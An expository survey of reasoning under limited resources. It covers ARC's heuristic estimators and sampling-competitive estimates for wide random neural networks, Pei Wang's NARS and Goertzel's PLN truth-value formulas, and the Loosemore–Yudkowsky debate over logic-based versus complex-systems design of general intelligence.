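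Their main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. By the prime number theorem, a random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln N)², and the expected number of pairs is

N / (ln N)²

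For N = 1,000,000, this gives about 5,200. Smaller numbers are more likely to be prime, so using 1/ln x for each x raises the estimate to about 6,250. The true count is 8,169.

Most of the remaining gap comes from treating the primality of x and x + 2 as independent. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 reduces the estimate by a quarter, because the probability that neither number is a multiple of 3 would be 4/9 if they were independent, but is 1/3 for x and x + 2. The same calculation for 5 reduces the estimate by a sixteenth, and larger primes have smaller effects. Together, the corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, giving about 8,250, which is within 1% of the true count.

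A valid argument can make an estimate worse. The correction for 2 alone raises the estimate from 6,250 to 12,500, which is further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues therefore don't require every new argument to improve the estimate.

The method can also be completely wrong. For pairs of primes that differ by 1, it gives the same initial estimate and implies that, with probability 1, there are infinitely many. In fact, 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability accounts only for coincidence, not for a connection the reasoner has overlooked.

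Mathematicians have nevertheless long used such arguments. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites one that Erdős and Ulam gave in 1971 for Fermat's last theorem, more than twenty years before anyone proved it. Christiano and colleagues sampled from a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. However, they were judging their own arguments and had no formal test to exclude bad ones.

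A formal test is what they want to build. A proof checker accepts a statement, rejects it, or remains undecided. A heuristic estimator would instead take a quantity and any set of arguments about it, and always return a best guess. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have:

- It estimates a known constant correctly.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so a proof that a quantity is at least zero keeps the estimate at least zero.
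- It ignores irrelevant arguments.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- It treats quantities as independent unless an argument connects them.

Simple candidates fail, such as an estimator that returns the midpoint of the range of probabilities that proofs allow. If nobody can prove anything about statements A and B, this estimator assigns a probability of one half to each of the four combinations of true and false, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties and posed finding one as an open problem.

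### Competing with random sampling

Christiano and colleagues worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that aims to use such estimates to predict what neural networks will do. The usual method is random sampling, which is impractical for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that occurs only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

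ARC's proposed matching sampling principle is that every type of network has an estimator that can do at least as well as random sampling in the same amount of time, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of parameters. The estimator must match sampling on average across many different questions about the network, because an explanation for only one question could simply state the answer.

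The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this but gives an example. Suppose the best available argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator checks. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would use 1 for only those 100 inputs and keep the default of 0 for the rest, until someone supplied a reason for the pattern.

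In 2025, ARC reported estimators that were competitive with sampling on several problems with random inputs, including estimating the probability that a random assignment satisfies a randomly generated logical formula. This is consistent with Roth's proof that estimating the number of satisfying assignments is intractable in the worst case, because ARC's result concerns the average over random formulas.

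The most detailed results are for neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random connection strengths, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before it. The goal is to estimate each network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

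For example, suppose a unit's input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the unit outputs the input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from ten thousand random samples would typically give an error of about 0.006, while the formula requires no sampling. Each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is also close to normal, and the program can repeat the calculation layer by layer.

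The inputs are not exactly normal, and they are correlated. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. In a network with n units per layer, tracking cumulants up to order K gives an average squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

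For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², about n times as long. The proof assumes that each unit computes a polynomial and that the target error is small enough.

In experiments with 256 units per layer, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current software, operations that hardly affect this count take up most of the running time, though Wu and colleagues expect that further programming could fix this.

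The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. In one test, it used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was below 30% of the true probability. That many samples would have about a 1% chance of including at least one such event.

### Networks that have learned something

Random networks have no practical use, and training gives a network structure that this method doesn't take into account. Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of samples to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than the standard method, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the network learned. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier work by ARC in which methods that used a network's internal workings also beat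 plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare events. However, sampling that favoured inputs likely to trigger the rare event did better still.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the "base case" of a proof by induction, with training as the steps still to come. ARC plans to build an explanation of the network as it trains, recording each piece of structure when it appears. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final layer of connections is trained. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still lists tools for identifying structure during training among the programme's needs.

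Wu and colleagues call the general conjecture bold. If it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess program would beat another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies. The evidence so far covers untrained networks.

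## Designs that assume scarce knowledge and resources

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while its knowledge and resources are insufficient. On this view, the purpose of intelligence is to cope with a lack of time and information, so a design should assume that lack from the beginning. Most approximation methods instead start from an exact answer, such as a posterior, and try to get close to it with less computation, which Wang thinks is the wrong starting point for a general intelligence.

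### Wang's argument

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A definition of intelligence should fit the human mind, leave room for other kinds of mind, and exclude ordinary programs such as those that sort lists.
2. Minds differ from ordinary programs because they cope with problems for which they have no complete procedure, or no time to run it.
3. A system that does this has a fixed capacity, may receive a new task with a time limit at any moment, and can't restrict what its tasks are about.
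4. Such a system can't guarantee a correct or optimal answer. New evidence may contradict any of its beliefs, and it has to ignore some possibilities that it knows are relevant.
5. It can still use its experience to predict the future and to divide its resources sensibly.
6. The right standard for its answers is therefore the best that its available knowledge and resources allow.

Wang calls the third point the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources. The argument is weakest where it infers from the lack of a guarantee that a new standard is needed. Chess programs don't play perfectly, but people can count their mistakes in endgames that computers have solved. An unattainable ideal can be a useful measure when people can calculate it, but they can't do so for most of the problems a general agent meets.

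The final standard also resembles bounded optimality, under which the ideal is the best program a machine can run. Wang objects that his system can't select from a given set of programs, because it has to assemble each solution from smaller steps under time pressure it can't predict. But the system is itself a program, so Russell and Subramanian's formula could in principle compare it with others. Wang's position supports a better objection, which is that the formula needs a probability for each environment, while he holds that a system can only assume the future will resemble the past, without even a probabilistic guarantee.

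Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they reject including resources in the definition. *A General Theory of Intelligence Chapter 2. Intelligent System* quotes their example that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Wang replies that intelligence tests have time limits, and that people don't usually regard trying every possibility as intelligent. Ordinary usage seems to support both sides, since people judging intelligence ignore the size of a brain but not how long it takes to answer.

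Wang counts a change as adaptive if it makes sense given the system's past experience, even if it makes things worse. This makes it hard to count poor results against a system. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) accept the assumption that knowledge and resources are insufficient but suggest the definition should also refer to capabilities.

### Belief as a summary of evidence

Wang's design is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS. It stores statements such as "crows are black things" and attaches two numbers to each. If w is the total amount of evidence about a statement and w+ is the amount in its favour, Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defines

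frequency: f = w+ / w

confidence: c = w / (w + k)

The constant k is usually 1. After one black crow, the frequency f is 1 and the confidence c is 0.5. After 10,000, f is still 1 but c is 0.9999. Confidence measures how well the frequency would withstand new evidence, and it never reaches 1 for anything learned from experience.

Shared properties also count as evidence in NARS. Whales live in water, as fish do, which supports "whales are fish", but they lack the gills that fish have, which counts against it. With only these two pieces of evidence, the frequency f is one half, although no whale is a fish. Frequency in NARS is therefore not the probability that a member of one group belongs to another.

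When NARS has two separate bodies of evidence about a statement, it pools them. Suppose one covers ten crows, nine of them black, which gives a frequency f = 0.9 and a confidence c = 10/11. The other covers four crows, three of them black, which gives f = 0.75 and c = 0.8. Together they contain twelve black crows out of fourteen, so the revised belief has f = 12/14, or about 0.86, and c = 14/15, or about 0.93. If the two bodies share evidence, NARS keeps the belief with the higher confidence instead, to avoid counting any evidence twice.

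Pooling also deals with contradictions. In a test case from *NAL-Examples* (Wang 2012), "birds are swimmers" has a frequency of 1 with confidence 0.8 in one belief and a frequency of 0 with confidence 0.5 in another. Pooling them gives a frequency of 0.8 with confidence 0.83. A contradiction in NARS affects one statement at a time, whereas in the logic of Klassen and colleagues it can make the agent believe everything.

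### Deduction and induction in NARS

Deduction joins two statements that share a term. In the 2001 version of the rules, the conclusion has

f = f₁f₂ / (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

c = c₁c₂ × (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

Suppose NARS has the revised belief about crows and observations of ten birds in a park, nine of which were crows. These formulas give f = 0.78 and c = 0.84 for "birds in the park are black". About five direct observations would give the same confidence, although the premises summarize 24 observations.

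Induction generalizes from a shared example. From "swans are white" and "swans are birds", both nearly certain, NARS concludes that birds are white, with a frequency of 1 but a confidence of at most 0.5, because it counts swans as a single piece of evidence. If it also has evidence of nine kinds of bird that are not white, pooling all ten cases lowers the frequency to 0.1.

Wang obtained the formulas by deciding what should follow when each premise is certainly true, certainly false or completely unknown, then choosing simple functions that fit those cases. Several functions usually fit, so the choice depends partly on his judgment. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore doubts that designers can set reasoning rules this way.

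NARS also has an ideal version, which it never runs and which only helps to define its terms. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) explains that the logic begins with this version, a system that has enough resources to know everything that follows from a finite set of statements, and for which every statement is true or false. The logic then replaces truth with evidence and fixed axioms with revisable beliefs. According to *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for NARS agents, the full logic has nine levels, from "is a kind of" statements up to plans, goals and self-monitoring. The part that deals with goals is still changing, since *Anti-Goal Reasoning* proposes an extension to resolve a paradox in it.

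### Competing for time and memory

NARS may have thousands of tasks in progress, including new observations, questions, goals and conclusions it has just derived. It can't follow any of them to its logical end. Each task has a priority, based on the system's experience, that determines how much processing it gets.

NARS keeps its concepts in a prioritized store that *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) calls a "bag". In the original design, the system draws from the bag at random but favours items with high priority. If the chance of selection is proportional to priority, a task with priority 0.8 is four times as likely to be drawn as one with priority 0.2. After drawing a task, the system combines it with a related belief, applies a rule, and adds the conclusion to its memory as a possible new task.

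Priorities decay over time, so an unproductive task gradually stops taking up processing time. When storage is full, a new item displaces one with low priority. Wang notes that forgetting can reduce the system's confidence. If NARS lost the belief based on fourteen crows and kept only the one based on four, its confidence would fall from 0.93 to 0.8.

NARS avoids the regress of metareasoning because it updates priorities by fixed rules instead of calculating the value of each step of thinking. It can also answer at any time with the best conclusion found so far. But it may answer the same question differently at another time, when different beliefs have high priority, and it may discard a fact it later needs.

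### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Ben Goertzel leads OpenCog, a project to build a general intelligence by combining several kinds of algorithm around a shared store of knowledge. Its reasoning method is Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). Goertzel (2024) explains in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* that he and his colleagues wanted PLN to resemble NARS when evidence was scarce and Bayesian statistics when it was plentiful.

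Each statement in PLN has a strength, which is its estimated probability, and a confidence in that estimate. PLN also gives every term a probability, namely the chance that a randomly chosen object in the current context is an example of it. NARS has no such numbers, and this is the main difference between their basic formulas. For A → B and B → C, PLN's standard deduction rule is

s_AC = s_AB × s_BC + (1 − s_AB) × (s_C − s_B × s_BC) / (1 − s_B)

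Suppose 90% of the birds in a park are crows and 86% of crows are black. Among all animals, 10% are crows and 20% are black, so about 13% of non-crow animals are black. The rule estimates the share of the park's birds that are black as 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.13, or about 0.79. It fills in the missing data by assuming that the park's crows are black as often as other crows, and that its other birds are black as often as non-crow animals in general. The second assumption is wrong if those other birds are all swans.

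Goertzel admits that such independence assumptions are crude, and PLN can use other assumptions when there is reason to. He suspects that NARS makes similar assumptions without stating them. Wang's derivation does require that the numbers it multiplies be independent, meaning that the system can learn nothing about one from the other.

The difference matters most in induction, where PLN reverses one of the premises with Bayes' rule. Suppose that among the animals at a lake, 20% are birds, 2% are swans and 10% are white. Swans then make up a tenth of the birds. If all swans are white and the other birds are white as often as other animals, PLN estimates that 17% of birds are white. From the same two premises, that swans are birds and that swans are white, NARS gets a frequency of 1 with low confidence. PLN's answer is more sensible here, but it requires the percentages of birds, swans and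 white animals at the lake. Goertzel points out that such percentages depend on the context. For example, "cat" is a more probable term than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but less probable in cosmic physics.

When the term probabilities are highly uncertain, PLN relies on them less and becomes more like NARS. Goertzel compares the two systems by multiplying strength by confidence in PLN and frequency by confidence in NARS. For the park example, PLN's simplified formula gives 0.77 × 0.85 and NARS gives 0.78 × 0.84, both about 0.65. He concludes that the products are often similar, but by his formulas they can differ for induction. If both premises have a strength or frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the product is 0.81 in PLN and 0.45 in NARS.

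### Choosing which inferences to attempt

Even with a good formula for each step, a reasoning system must still choose which steps to take. If every statement can combine with 20 others, about 10^13 ten-step chains start from any one of them. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes OpenCog's successor, calls this choice the biggest challenge for PLN and for every other logical reasoning system.

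*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes a design for Hyperon that includes a process for spreading attention from one item to associated ones. Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, is meant to let a person or another program add conditions that block some inferences or give others priority. In 2023, this programmable control still depended on unfinished parts of the language, and developers were building a proof of concept. Flexible software makes it easier to test rules for control, but a person or program still has to find good ones.

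Learning could help with the formulas by making PLN's rules depend less on a designer's assumptions. *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Potapov, Belikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version of PLN that adjusts both its truth values and its rules by backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks.

### The Bayesian objection

Norton (2011) describes the Bayesian claim that people who form and update their beliefs by the rules of probability will not reach contradictory judgments about evidence. NARS breaks these rules, and a simple bet shows the danger. To decide how to bet, it combines frequency and confidence into an expectation:

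e = c × (f − ½) + ½

Suppose a bird must be a crow, a duck or a swan, and NARS has no evidence about which. Confidence is zero for all three possibilities, so e is one half for each. NARS would pay 50 cents for a ticket on each possibility, but only one ticket will pay $1, so it would be certain to lose 50 cents. Wang designed e so that its values for a statement and its negation always add up to 1, but this doesn't prevent the loss when there are three possibilities. Further reasoning might lower the prices, but there is no guarantee that this will happen before NARS has to bet.

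Wang replies that NARS judges each statement on its own evidence, so its beliefs are more like many separate probability distributions than a single one. With insufficient resources, no system can guarantee that all its beliefs are consistent. Checking consistency exactly is hard, which supports him. Giving a logical formula a probability of 1 is coherent only if the formula is satisfiable, so a fast general test for coherence would also solve satisfiability. But a system should still avoid mistakes that take little computation to detect. Prices in logical induction can also be incoherent for a time, but a very simple trader could exploit a reasoner that kept overpaying for the three tickets.

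Wang also argues that a single probability doesn't record how much evidence supports it. An estimate of 90% should change more easily after ten crows than after ten thousand, and Bayes' rule can't always revise the background knowledge that went into the prior. Bayesians can meet the first point by giving a probability to each possible frequency. In fact, with k = 1, Wang's expectation equals

(w+ + ½) / (w + 1)

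This formula follows from Bayes' rule with a suitable prior, and MC-AIXI-CTW, the context-tree version of AIXI, uses it at each leaf. Wang acknowledges the similarity to such Bayesian results but rejects the assumption that there is a true frequency to estimate. Wang and Bayesians can therefore agree on the number for a single statement, but they disagree about whether a limited system should try to make all its numbers consistent with one another.

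### What NARS and PLN have been shown to do

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, assembled 1,000 reasoning problems in English, each with the answer "true", "false" or "uncertain". 400 of them need one or two steps, 300 need three to five, and 300 need six to nine. A program translated a logical version of each problem into Narsese, the language of NARS. OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS, then ran for 20 cycles before answering. In one problem, Jasiah loves drawings and values creativity, and anyone who does both is artistic. It is uncertain whether he is innovative, because no premise mentions innovation.

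Gabriel and Wang discarded every problem that ONA didn't answer correctly, so its perfect score on the remaining 1,000 doesn't measure its accuracy. They also count a missing answer as "uncertain", so ONA can get a problem whose correct answer is "uncertain" right merely by running out of cycles. The translation can also change a problem, since it turns "if A, then B or C" into the stronger claim "if A, then B" and "if A, then C".

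Other researchers have compared ONA with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method from 1989 that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* used Space Invaders, Pong and a robot in a grid world, and claims that ONA adapts to new circumstances with little data. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson (2023), in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, used a range of tasks that require a sequence of actions. A machine-generated summary of that paper describes ONA as competitive, especially where the same action can have different results, but such a summary is weak evidence. Basic Q-learning is also much easier to beat than current deep reinforcement learning.

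Researchers have also applied NARS to practical problems, including the driver collision warnings mentioned above. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) describes what its authors believed was the first use of NARS for real-time visual reasoning. These projects show that NARS can work as part of a larger system, but not how much it contributes.

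None of these tests shows how NARS would perform against a current language model or a modern deep reinforcement learning agent on the same tasks. The evidence for PLN doesn't show how it would compare with them either. Goertzel compares the formulas of PLN and NARS but doesn't test either system on a task, and the 2023 account of Hyperon describes software still under construction.

Wang doesn't expect NARS to beat specialized methods, and advises anyone who already has an efficient design for an application to use that design. He expects NARS to be useful when unfamiliar tasks arrive without warning, and argued in 2019 that deep learning has trouble learning in real time from data that arrive piece by piece. The contrast is less sharp now that prior-fitted networks and recent language models can revise their predictions from new data in the prompt without retraining, although this alone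 leaves no lasting change in the network. A fair test of Wang's claim would give NARS and one of these models the same stream of unfamiliar tasks, with equal limits on time and memory.

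## The dispute between logic-based and complex-systems design

The designers of NARS and PLN chose their rules by asking what a correct reasoner should conclude, then looked for ways to apply those rules in limited time. Some researchers who study complex systems think this is the wrong order. A complex system, in their sense, has many interacting parts, and nobody can in practice derive its overall behaviour from the rules for the parts. If minds are like this, designers can't know in advance which rules will produce intelligence, and have to build candidate systems to find out. Richard Loosemore defended this view in 2005 on SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI, against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wanted to make advanced AI safe for humanity.

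### What each side meant

"Logic-based" was a loose label for both symbolic logic, in which a program derives sentences from other sentences, and Bayesian designs, in which it updates probabilities. Both approaches start by choosing correct rules of reasoning and then try to make them fast enough. Yudkowsky did not expect a machine to run the exact rules. *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005) quotes a message in which he explains that he uses Bayesian inference and expected utility to measure the power of an intelligence. He compares this to measuring the lift of a wing, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build an aeroplane but helps a great deal.

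Yudkowsky also had a safety reason for wanting theory first. He accepted that people sometimes build technology without knowing what they are doing. But he wanted to build a Friendly AI, one that reliably acts in humanity's interest, and for that purpose he had renounced "blind exploration". He meant to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it.

The complex-systems side expected to find working mechanisms by experiment. In a 2007 workshop paper, Loosemore developed this into a research method he called "theoretical psychology". Researchers would build many systems with different local mechanisms and measure how each one performs as a whole. Loosemore later cited this paper and *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (2013) as published versions of the argument.

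A researcher could belong to both camps. Ben Goertzel had already treated the mind as a set of interlocking networks in *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997), and Loosemore said that Goertzel readily accepted some complexity in his own designs.

### Loosemore's argument

*Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006) restates the case he had made the year before. It has four steps:

1. When many simple parts exchange messages and adapt, the whole usually becomes chaotic or gets stuck. In the remaining cases it behaves in regular ways that nobody can derive from the rules for the parts.
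2. A general intelligence must form its own concepts and connect them to the world, which requires parts of this kind.
3. Designers therefore can't choose rules for the parts on the grounds that they resemble the behaviour they want from the whole. Bayesian parts may not produce a good Bayesian reasoner.
4. Absolute guarantees that such a system will be friendly are impossible.

Loosemore compares the Bayesian designer to someone laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface. The tiles fit a small patch but not the whole surface. Similarly, a Bayesian program might work well with a few pieces of knowledge that its programmer has carefully arranged, then stop working as it tries to learn more.

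He later gave an example in which 99% of a mind's workings make sense to an observer, while the other 1% seem pointless but keep the rest in balance. A designer who builds a tidy version without the 1% gets a machine that doesn't work. The designer can't tell from the failure what is missing, because the missing mechanisms have no obvious connection to what they do.

Loosemore thought a general intelligence could be built. He did not claim to have proved his case, and in a 2006 postscript he acknowledged that a full Bayesian system might not be complex, though he called the evidence that it would be complex "overwhelming". He later described his argument as one about risk, in which researchers should choose methods that would work even if the problem is real, because nobody can find out in advance whether it is.

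### Predicting and building in Conway's Life

Loosemore illustrates the first step with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead. In each generation, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Loosemore claims that no function could take these rules and return all the regular patterns they produce.

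Mathematicians have proved a related claim, that no method can tell for every pattern in the Game of Life whether it eventually dies out. People have built a universal computer out of Life patterns, so such a method would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Exhaustive search can still find every repeating pattern up to a fixed size and period, but the number of candidates doubles with each extra cell.

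Two five-cell patterns in Conway's Game of Life show how much predictability can vary under the same rules. The glider reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps, so after 4,000 steps it will have moved 1,000 cells across and 1,000 down, if nothing gets in its way. There is no known shortcut for predicting the fate of the R-pentomino, which has to be run for 1,103 steps before it settles into simple objects, having released six gliders.

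The glider in Conway's Game of Life is predictable enough to build with. In 1970, Bill Gosper's team at MIT found a gun that fires a glider every 30 steps. Two gliders that meet at the right angle and moment destroy each other, so builders can use streams of gliders as signals and make logic gates from their collisions. They can predict what the resulting machines will do because they use only parts whose behaviour they know. Programmers write predictable programs in much the same way, even though no method can predict what an arbitrary program will do.

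The first step is therefore true of many systems but doesn't automatically apply to one designed to be predictable. Loosemore answered that he never meant to rely on uncomputability. He was making an observation about mechanisms, that when parts depend on one another in tangled, nonlinear ways, the whole tends to have regularities that nobody can analyse. He admitted that no fixed list of features identifies these systems, which makes it hard to say whether a particular design is one of them.

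The history of the Game of Life still gives him some support. Conway's group noticed the glider while following the R-pentomino; nobody had derived it from the rules. Gosper's team found the glider gun by experimenting on a computer. People engineered patterns from these parts after finding them by experiment.

### Learning concepts from experience

Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a mind needs besides a reasoning engine. Loosemore complained that programmers usually define a system's symbols themselves, which hides the hardest part of the work, connecting symbols to things in the world. He suspected that making this connection takes more intelligence than reasoning does. Yudkowsky conceded that programmers had often defined the symbols themselves. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, for example, explained probability theory with an imaginary robot whose hypotheses were already written.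 But Yudkowsky thought Bayesian theory could also explain how symbols connect to the world, since AIXI could learn to walk across a room.

AIXI needs unlimited computation, so this reply does not identify a mechanism that a real machine could use. Loosemore wanted to see a working system that formed new and increasingly abstract concepts, far from anything its programmers had supplied, without mechanisms liable to make it a complex system. MC-AIXI-CTW, the context-tree agent, learned small games from raw percepts, but its designers didn't expect it to cope with real images or sound. Neural networks have since learned a wide range of concepts from text and images, and they consist of many simple parts that adapt to one another. This supports the second step for the systems built so far, but it doesn't prove that no other kind would work.

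### Ellipses and epicycles

Loosemore compared Bayesians to the followers of Ptolemy, who explained planetary motion with epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger ones. In his view, both groups mistake a formula that roughly describes a system for the mechanism inside it. Yudkowsky challenged him to name three subtleties of real intelligence and offered to explain how Bayes' rule, expected utility and Solomonoff induction would handle each one with infinite computing power. Loosemore replied that a Ptolemaic astronomer could have made the same offer with infinitely many epicycles.

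This argument is right about mechanisms. Enough epicycles can trace almost any repeating path, so a good fit is not evidence that planets move on them. Likewise, AIXI can in principle match any computable pattern of behaviour, so a Bayesian description of something people do is weak evidence that the brain uses Bayes' rule.

Yudkowsky changed the analogy by supposing that planets move in ellipses, but that ellipses are too hard to compute. Astronomers would then have to use epicycles, but they should remember that the true path is an ellipse and use that knowledge to find good epicycles that are easy to compute.

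The orbit of Mars shows how this could work. Its eccentricity, a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle, is about 0.093. An astronomer who knows the equations for the ellipse can expand them as a series and keep the largest terms. These terms describe an off-centre circle, shifted by 14% of its radius, and one epicycle that turns twice per orbit and has a radius 4.7% of the circle's. The position they give is within 0.5% of the orbit's radius of the true one. The astronomer can derive the sizes of both circles and a bound on the error from the theory.

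Loosemore replied the next day that Yudkowsky had missed the point. He accepted that an infinitely large computer could handle any situation, but objected that a finite Bayesian machine would have to show the same kind of behaviour in its parts and in the whole. He said that people who study complex systems had never seen this happen, and that such a machine would be "an utter freak". He compared his position to that of Copernicus, who could argue only that his model was simpler, since it used at least as many circles as Ptolemy's and explained no additional observations.

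The two men were largely answering different questions. Loosemore asked what parts a working mind contains, and Yudkowsky asked what standard should guide the people who build one. Using a standard to guide design has worked well, at least for particular methods. Gibbs sampling, variational inference and GFlowNets all aim at a posterior that their users can't compute, and their designers derived them from its mathematical form.

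Existing systems give mixed evidence on Loosemore's question. In context tree weighting, the parts match the whole, since each node takes a Bayesian average and so does the entire tree. But its designer decides in advance what kind of pattern it can find. In a prior-fitted network, no part applies Bayes' rule, yet the network's predictions can come very close to exact Bayesian ones. Designers who wanted Bayesian behaviour would have ruled out this approach if they had required the parts to be Bayesian too.

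### When imitating the ideal makes things worse

*Against strong bayesianism* questions whether an unattainable ideal is a useful guide. In its dialogue, a character called Bob admits that nobody can be exactly Bayesian with finite computation but recommends trying to be more like an ideal Bayesian. The other speaker points out that ideal Bayesians don't update on old evidence, since they already considered every hypothesis when the evidence arrived.

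A limited reasoner who copied this habit would make serious mistakes. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity in 1915, the observation was more than fifty years old, but it was still excellent evidence for the theory. Physicists were right to count it because none of them had considered the theory before.

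Imitating one feature of an ideal can therefore hurt a reasoner that lacks the others. Similarly, correcting the estimate of the number of twin primes only for divisibility by 2 made it less accurate. The ideal can still be useful, but a designer has to prove or measure that each step towards it is an improvement.

A related debate concerns how precise a theory of intelligence can be. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in 2018 for the attitude that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum in one line and calculate with it exactly. Biological fitness is a useful idea, but it depends on so many details of an animal's body and surroundings that no short formula gives its value.

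Critics of rationality realism argue that engineers can rarely use an imprecise theory to build anything two or more levels of abstraction above it. The theory of electric circuits is precise enough for engineers to build logic gates, then processors, then operating systems, relying on each level to work as they build the next. If theories of rationality stay imprecise and a working general intelligence is two or more levels above them, they will be of little help in building it.

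Defenders reply that biology would be much poorer without the theory of evolution, even though fitness is a messy concept. A theory can organize a field even if no one can calculate a design from it. Some also distinguish between ways of making an ideal computable. AIXItl makes an uncomputable agent computable but gains little, whereas logical induction replaced the ideal with a new standard and solved new problems in the process. Ngo later wrote that he had come to hold a view very close to the one he had criticized.

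### Fast search and compact knowledge

In December 2015, on a mailing list about general intelligence, Jim Bromer took a position between the two camps. He said he did not believe in purely logic-based AI, but he was looking for a polynomial-time method for satisfiability because he thought it would advance many kinds of complex computation, including general intelligence.

A fast test for satisfiability would make logical deduction fast, at least for true-or-false formulas. It might not make exact probabilities fast to compute, but Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that it would give a fast way to estimate the number of solutions to a formula to within any chosen percentage. A machine could then approximate conditional probabilities in any Bayesian network. Most specialists, however, expect that no such test exists.

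Bromer saw a second obstacle, which fast search would not remove. Numbers have a compact notation. With ten symbols and a rule about position, a person can write any of 10^57 numbers using at most 57 digits. Bromer knew of no evidence that general knowledge breaks down into a similarly convenient set of components. Without such a set, a program has to search through "heaps of stuff" to find a good response, and the search becomes more complicated as its model of the world becomes more detailed.

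He raised a similar problem for Bayesian methods. If the probabilities of events keep changing, even in a regular cycle, a method that assumes fixed probabilities will not predict the events well. A designer can add hypotheses about cycles, but there are about a billion repeating yes-or-no patterns of length 30 alone. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which kinds of pattern to include, so the designer must choose them.

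Bromer also doubted neural networks. He thought they lost important knowledge by mixing its components together, though he admitted he was surprised by how much researchers had achieved with them.

### The claim that general intelligence is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, draw a much stronger conclusion than Loosemore from similar premises. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They say that nobody can build such a model for a complex system like the brain. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, just as a perpetual motion machine is for physical ones. They extend the claim to machines with the general abilities of a crow.

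Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that "cannot" here could mean either that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, and they offer the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility, but they give no comparable proof. They rely instead on a survey of existing methods and on the opinions of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg. Rapaport adds that a textbook they cite on complex systems takes the opposite view and describes such systems as algorithmic.

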